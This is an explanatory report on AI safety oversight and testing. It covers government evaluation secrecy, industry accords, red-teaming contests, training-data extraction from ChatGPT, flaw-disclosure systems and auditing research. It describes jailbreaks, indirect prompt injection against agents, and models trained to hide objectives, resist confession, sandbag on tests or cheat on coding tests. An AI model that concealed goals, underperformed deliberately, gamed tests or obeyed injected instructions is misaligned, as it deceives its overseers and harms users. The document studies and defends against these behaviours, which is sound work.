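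Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to ask what justified blocking CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He was particularly concerned about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that CAISI had left these topics out of its latest evaluations.

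He also asked about CAISI's leadership. In April, the administration had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director.

The centre still published some work. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which Khanna quoted in the same letter. In October the centre, by then renamed, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the document, which advises developers and does not assess any model. The Associated Press was therefore right that the centre had cut back, but overstated the change when it reported in November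 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The assessments that Budd and Khanna cited as published were all of Chinese models, so they contain no findings about the American models that most Americans use.

White House control over the centre has also grown. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a 12 October report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials to report directly to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press, some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. If the centre regularly published its results, outsiders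 could compare them with their own and detect such changes more easily.

### What secrecy protects

Some of the programme has to be secret, including the details of successful attacks and the benchmark questions. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorised answers. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Companies might refuse to take part if they expected details of their unreleased products to leak.

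None of this explains why the framework itself has to be secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, structure and requirements. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework because it was working on its own AI rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

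The letter overstates one point when it warns that the review carries a power to deny the public access to a model, because section 3(c) rules out using the order for that. But the warning also illustrates the problem with secrecy, since people who can't read the framework can't find out how officials handle a model they consider dangerous. By 3 September, federal agencies had also been sued over the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Critics included Protect Democracy, an advocacy group.

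The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it a week later. Neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had voluntarily disclosed that his company submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". His disclosure is welcome, but "productive" could describe a review that found nothing or one that found a serious flaw in time to fix it.

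A modest public baseline could list the general types of task in the government's benchmark, the models it tested, how long it had them, how deep its access went, and whether each one crossed the threshold. The questions and the working attacks would stay classified. NIST already runs a testing programme with sequestered data, which developers don't get to see, so the questions can stay secret without the whole method being secret. An adversary might be interested to learn that a model crossed the threshold, but companies already advertise their models' cyber abilities, so the extra risk seems small. Publishing the baseline would let outside researchers check whether the tests made sense, and would prevent a company from implying that the government had approved a model it had barely looked at.

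### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised safety measures of their own. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, which means that no court will enforce it.

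Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both. The accord covers risks that the June order leaves out. But the auditor examines whether the company's controls work properly, not what the model can do, so a company with undemanding controls could pass.

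The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

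The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they will presumably apply. This may be deliberate, since a good auditor could help write the standards. But an auditor hired by the company could also help make the tests easy to pass. The announced milestones don't include a date for the first audit report, a requirement to publish it, or any mention of whether the auditor gets access to the weights.

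The auditors will also depend on the companies they assess. In interviews for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators and companies said that the science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. NPR described an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid without uniform rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Auditors may therefore have to make many judgement calls about companies that can replace them the following year.

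AP noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The accord may be useful mainly because six companies signed it and it sets a few dates the public can hold them to, so anyone can point out if a company has no auditor in January. The accord also says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

### Where outside review is a legal duty

Illinois has already made part of this compulsory. Its law SB 315 requires safety audits, which Crowell & Moring lists among recent state measures that mostly concern transparency plans and incident reports. A statute applies to every company that fits its definition, and a company can't withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient. The accord covers only the six companies that signed it, so another company that trains an equally powerful model has no obligations under it.

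Federal action could undo the Illinois law's audit requirement. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. If Congress adopted a standard that overrode state laws but did not require audits, Illinois's requirement would no longer apply. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

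Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. Neither American order imposed such a duty. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 2023 US threshold. A model trained with as much computing power as Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU threshold, and publishing its weights would not exempt it from the testing requirement.

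The Act doesn't require outside testers. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and couldn't appoint any. Companies could abuse both exceptions, since they make the first judgement about whether each applies. But they have to explain that judgement to the EU's AI Office, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

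A company can refuse to sign the European code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show regulators that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. A company that declines the American review has no such obligation. Under the European code, however, companies send the detailed evidence to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so European researchers may also learn little about what the evaluators found.

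## Public contests and outside reports on closed models

Public contests are open to thousands of outsiders and usually end in published results, unlike the government's classified tests. Contestants have only black-box access to a closed model, whereas entrants in OpenAI's later gpt-oss challenge could download the weights.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The first big event of this kind took place at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public red-teaming assessment of language models. AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the event. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that supplied the eight models.

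Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task. The organisers also brought in community college students and other people who rarely get to test new technology.

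Contestants found it fairly hard to make the models break their own rules and easy to make them say false things. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives success rates of 76 per cent for faulty mathematics, 61 per cent for geographic misinformation and 45 per cent for legal misinformation. These are shares of the attempts that contestants submitted for judging, and those who failed at a task had little reason to submit anything. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models make such errors.

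The organisers published their report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. They concluded that the most successful approaches, such as role play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary chatbot use. For example, a user who confidently states something false, with no intent to attack the model, may get agreement instead of a correction. The organisers also found that the models did not radicalise users who sent aggressive messages. The models mostly matched the harmfulness of what users wrote, which could still reinforce those users' views.

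The finding about ordinary use is a good argument for inviting the public. Professionals who focus on elaborate attacks could easily overlook a fault that appears when someone confidently misremembers the law. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, told ITPro Today that public exercises bring in more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team.

The results are much less useful for judging any particular model. The data did not identify the vendors, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete products with extra safety layers. People from Cohere and Google also helped write the report, and the companies involved received it in advance for review, although the report describes its analysis as independent.

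The AI Village set a harder task in 2024. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that entrants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the developer's published description of the model. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the new focus on process and rigour. One bad reply may be a fluke, but if an entrant shows that a model regularly falls short of its description, the developer needs to fix the problem.

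### Anthropic's invited test and public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company built them. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate many examples of each. They then trained the classifiers on these examples. The classifier for Claude's replies produces a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

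Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. It had already paid invited testers to look for one. The table compares that test with the public challenge, whose results come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Invited test | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
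|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | 405 people chosen from 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Who took part | 183 active testers | 13,960 people, of whom 339 passed at least one level |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours over two months | More than 10,000 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons, one per level |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | An automated grader |
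| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four entrants, one with a universal jailbreak |

Nobody passed all eight levels of the public challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. On the third day, it had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added prize money for the other two finishers.

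Anthropic's summary of the challenge mentions 339 participants and gives the full count of 13,960 in a footnote. The smaller number is a reasonable guide to how many skilled people took part, but it leaves out everyone who failed the first level. About one entrant in 41 passed that level, and about one in 85 of those passed all eight.

The two tests differed too much to show that the crowd beat the experts. The invited testers faced a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impossible to sell but much easier to defend. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the public challenge presumably used something closer to that version.

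The public contestants also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from the grader when an answer was detailed enough, while someone who wanted a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them once it saw a successful attack.

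Even in the invited test, participants got some forbidden information out of the model. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so different questions could have made the same safeguard look much better or worse.

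One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. A programming error in the software around it had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with most of them. In a simple model, they gave such a person a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

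0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the person gets one chance at each. Someone who is stuck can ask again or look elsewhere, and a trained chemist might need help with only one step. It makes sense to pay the largest prize for a universal jailbreak, but the partial successes are important too, and "no universal jailbreak" is a poor summary of them.

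### Almost two million attempts on AI agents

A month later, a larger contest tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and web browsers. Researchers from its host, Gray Swan AI, and one of its sponsors, the UK AI Security Institute, reported the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Other sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over about four weeks, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made around 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts worked, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the contestants targeted.

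Some contestants typed their attacks directly into the chat. Others used indirect attacks, where they hid the harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent. This is a particular problem for agents, because an indirect attack can come from someone who has no account with the developer and has never met the user.

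The 62,000 successes amount to about 3.4 per cent of all attempts, which may sound low. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.034, the chance of at least one success is about 50 per cent after 20 attempts and 97 per cent after 100. These figures are rough, because attempts are not fully independent and the rate varied between models. The contest's organisers saw the same pattern when they reran the best attacks on 19 models. The models broke the rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours after one query, and most did so for nearly all the behaviours after 10 to 100 queries.

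Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. The organisers kept the collected attacks on a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models to pass that test.

### What zero successes can rule out

A contest is harder to interpret when every participant fails than when someone finds a working attack. The 183 invited testers found no universal jailbreak, but it is unclear how much can be concluded from that.

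Suppose that each tester independently has the same probability p of finding one. The probability that all n testers fail is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as implausible if it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value of p that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 183, this is about 1.6 per cent. The test is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in twenty such testers could break the prototype. It does not rule out that one in a hundred could, because there would then still have been a 16 per cent chance that all 183 would fail.

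In the public challenge, one of the 339 people who passed a level found a universal jailbreak within a week. If each of the 183 invited testers had had the same one-in-339 chance, their test would have found no universal jailbreak about 58 per cent of the time.

Even the 1.6 per cent is too optimistic, because the testers were not independent. Jailbreakers read the same papers and follow each other on social media, so many of them try the same things. If 183 people tried only 40 distinct approaches, the limit rises to about 7 per cent. The formula also applies only to people like those who took part, working under the same rules for the same rewards. Anthropic offered the invited testers up to $15,000 per report and paid when an answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. A criminal group or a government might try for longer and seek more detailed answers.

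The length of a contest also affects how much its result shows. If Anthropic had ended the public challenge after five days, it could truthfully have said that thousands of people had tried and none had passed every level. A developer that reports that no one succeeded should therefore say how many people tried, for how long, what they could win and what counted as success. DEF CON's 50-minute sessions worked well for finding common mistakes, but they would have provided almost no evidence that a safeguard was strong.

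A limit on p is also a poor guide to the eventual harm, because a successful attacker can share the method with everyone else. If one person in ten thousand can break a safeguard and posts the method online, the other 9,999 can use it.

Adding testers who work differently yields more information than adding more testers of the same kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) tested a successor to Anthropic's classifiers for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. They recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, but the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system.

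### How outsiders got training data out of ChatGPT

Some of the most important findings come from people the developer did not invite to test its model. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. He and his colleagues did not understand the cause until 31 July, when they compared ChatGPT's output with a public collection of training text, found long passages that matched word for word, and realized that the model was repeating parts of its training data.

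Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, which can include private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT looked about 50 times more private than earlier models under standard tests. Their attack made it stop responding like a chatbot and release memorised text about 150 times as often as before. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in fees. Some of the output contained real people's contact details.

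OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so to show that the text was memorised and not invented, the researchers collected nine terabytes of public internet text, of the sort developers use for training, and searched it for matches. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. They chose that threshold after checking how much recent news articles overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap above 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure. Their work on a closed model also relied heavily on open models, whose training data anyone can download, because they could try out their methods there and check every answer.

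*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, says that people had probably spent more than a billion hours with ChatGPT and that, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how often it could release training data. In early August 2023, several independent researchers had found the same odd behaviour but, like Nasr at first, did not realise that the text was training data. A crowd can run into a flaw without recognising it, and recognising this one took a nine-terabyte data set and years of research on memorisation.

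The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after a 90-day coordinated disclosure period, which is common in computer security. Because the end date was fixed, OpenAI couldn't keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. The researchers had found no other commercial model vulnerable to the same attack, so they didn't have to negotiate with several companies at once.

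OpenAI's repair seems to have worked only in part. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes an attempt to repeat the attack in ChatGPT, which refused the request. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that its reporter could still make the attack work on a version of the model that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service. A developer that licenses a closed model to a partner may have to make sure that the partner installs repairs too.

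The researchers also distinguished an exploit, a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter can block one kind of prompt within a day, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different prompt might release it. The researchers recommended testing the underlying model before safety training as well as the finished product, because safety training had hidden the problem from standard tests.

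### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Nasr and several of his colleagues worked for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, and others held university posts. A student who made the same discovery alone might have worried about losing her account or facing legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such fears hold back useful research. Developers' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that finds safety flaws. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes image generators, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing work.

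Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under US computer-hacking or copyright law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts and would offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspended. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, protect private data, report what they found promptly and keep it confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only one to decide who had acted in good faith. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

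Longpre and colleagues argue convincingly that the legal promise would not protect criminals who claim to be researchers. A court or other reviewer would look at what the person did, and someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would lose the protection. Terms of service also do little to deter people who are willing to break the law.

The objection is stronger against the technical promise, because account suspensions are meant to stop harm before it happens. If a company leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a weapon, finding bad faith afterward is too late. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and would be responsible for any misuse. This would work for professors and their students but would do less for independent testers, who would depend mostly on appeals even though the proposal is supposed to help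 them too.

Legal uncertainty also affects which models people study. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could run the weights on their own computers, without a company account that could be closed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who chose this kind of research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred.

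In response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the authors thought the scope was still unclear.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Testers with nothing to fear may still not know where to report a flaw. In 2025 more than 30 researchers, including some who had found the ChatGPT flaw, proposed a shared reporting system, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre was again one of the leaders. The plan, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), combined legal protection with a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to all affected companies and track repairs.

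The coordination centre makes sense because the same flaw can affect many models, as the agent contest had shown that spring. Without one, a researcher whose jailbreak works on six companies' models has to report it to each company separately, and any company she overlooks won't be told.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes should not handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The ChatGPT case supports Google's point about the underlying vulnerability, but a company that needs years to fix a weakness still benefits from knowing about current attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the reporting system well but also has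 a professional interest in it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but testers must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars testers from publishing even flaws it has already fixed, unless the company consents. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gives for such reports, and received only an automatic reply.

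The agreements are a step backwards from the practice Nasr and his colleagues followed. Under their 90-day arrangement, the public would have learned of the flaw even if OpenAI objected. The newer agreements let the developer keep a finding secret permanently, and it's unclear whether the tester may even warn another company whose model has the same weakness. A working jailbreak needs to be withheld until the developer has blocked it, but that doesn't justify hiding its discovery or how long the repair took.

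Anthropic started a more open programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can join without signing an agreement. Testers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model days after launch over an alleged jailbreak.

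Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record that a developer knew of a danger could later help an injured person prove negligence. This is a good argument for sending reports through an independent body. The body would keep its own dated copies, so a company would gain no legal advantage by ignoring them. It would need far better security than an ordinary database, because its collection of working attacks on many companies' models would attract thieves.

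*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a version of the system in July 2026. The free tool, FLARE-AI, turns one submission into a report for every affected developer and for public bodies that coordinate security repairs. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. Its creators had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different information and used incompatible categories. Anthropic and Google were among those who advised on the design. At launch, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

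## An experiment on what auditors find with and without the weights

Contestants who attack a closed model see only its replies. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much more auditors can find with deeper access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, none of which knew the goal, to investigate the model. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could use the model only through an API, did not.

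### How Anthropic planted the goal

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI model that has learned from people's preferences to score the chatbot's answers. Training changes the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher. If the reward model scores some kinds of answer too highly, the chatbot can learn to give those answers even when they don't help users. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that had the general goal of exploiting such errors and wouldn't admit it.

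They trained the model in three stages. First, it learned from made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. Next, further training rewarded it for acting on these biases. Finally, it learned to resist questions designed to make it confess. Resisting fitted its goal, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the three stages on an open-weight model.

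The researchers kept five of the biases out of the second stage. The replicated model exploited those five too, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a collection of habits.

### How three teams found it

The API team had no access to the training data or the model's internal workings, according to UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, an account from the United Nations University. The winning teams drew on both. Their most important white-box tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into parts people can interpret. If a is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

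a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most f values to zero, so a handful of features account for any one activation. A researcher can guess what a feature represents by looking up the texts that activate it most strongly.

The auditors found autoencoder features connected with reward-model biases and traced them to the made-up documents. Sometimes this worked after a semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning, had failed. In other cases, the search produced similar results without the autoencoder.

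The model also revealed information about the biases more often when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it answered as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks's group got such information in 1.2 per cent of samples with this technique, and in 11.4 per cent when the model completed a third-person description of an assistant. If samples are independent, the first technique has about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one hint in 100 samples, and the second has about a 91 per cent chance in 20. Neither technique requires the weights, but an ordinary chat page doesn't allow them. An outsider with a more flexible interface might have found the goal, provided she recognised the hint. On the replicated model, however, both techniques almost never worked after the last stage of training.

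### What four teams can prove

Only one team lacked deep access, so the result is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway because its members were less skilled or less lucky, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. Anthropic couldn't repeat the game with the same people because they now knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, acknowledges that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

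The teams also had no problem-free model to examine, so the game could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. This matters because a developer that gets a warning about every model will soon stop acting on the warnings.

Planting a flaw gives researchers a right answer to check against, which they lack when they audit a real model. But it probably made this audit easier, because the training data contained documents that described the misbehaviour outright. A developer whose model picked up a similar goal by accident would be unlikely to have such documents.

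### Separating the weights from the training data

The API team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Results from the autoencoder don't separate the two either, because Anthropic had trained it on the made-up documents. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder that hadn't been trained on those documents. They found a feature that was active when the replicated model exploited several quite different biases, and also when it read the documents. But the feature was also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers who picked it out already knew what to look for. They ran no audit game, so they couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

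Anthropic also replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the original model's goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both very important to the agents' success. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, though, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

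The best evidence that the weights can be enough comes from a 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal on the inner workings of models. Researchers gave auditing agents a newer white-box tool called an NLA, and these agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents without the tool. They could succeed without the training data that had planted the goal, and the researchers hadn't used that data to build the tool either.

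It therefore seems that the training data made the audit easier, but that an auditor with good enough tools can do without it. This is encouraging for audits of open-weight models whose training data is private.

### Fifty-six flawed models

An experiment with a single planted goal can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

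The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best of all the black-box and white-box tools raised this to 58.0 per cent. It was a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue.

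White-box tools helped only with some models. Among those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. For models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

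This should lower confidence in the 2025 result. Marks's model had also learned about its goal from documents, so it may have resembled the kind of model that white-box tools work best on.

But the agent often failed to use good evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model secretly cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A skilled person might have understood the clue. The agent also had no training data to search and couldn't retrain the models, so *AuditBench* covers only part of what deep access allows.

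In another 2026 study, Anthropic compared ways of explaining models' behaviour and found that no predictor with interpretability tools beat one given only the transcript.

### Models that conceal an ability

Besides hidden goals, an audit can miss sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. Safety decisions often depend on tests of dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbagged on them could reach the public with too few safeguards.

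In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team of three or four people tried to identify the two. For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

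Retraining was much more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagging model's full ability. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a better score after training didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is, because she needs to see its best performance more than she needs to explain its low scores. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a precaution, but warn that models that learn to sandbag on their own might resist it better than these did.

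The game involved one team of auditors and two sandbagging models, both based on the same model, so the scores don't indicate how often auditors would succeed elsewhere. The game does show that reading a model's internals can give very different results from retraining it.

### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024, before these experiments, that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A developer that knows a black-box tester's questions can correct the answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably reveal the flaw, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer. A black-box tester who finds a flaw learns little about its cause, so the developer may patch only the examples she reported.

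They also wanted auditors to see how a developer had built the model, including its training data and the results of internal tests. Outside researchers had searched widely used training data sets and found hateful and abusive material that the sets' creators had overlooked. An auditor with the internal test results can concentrate on what the developer hasn't tested.

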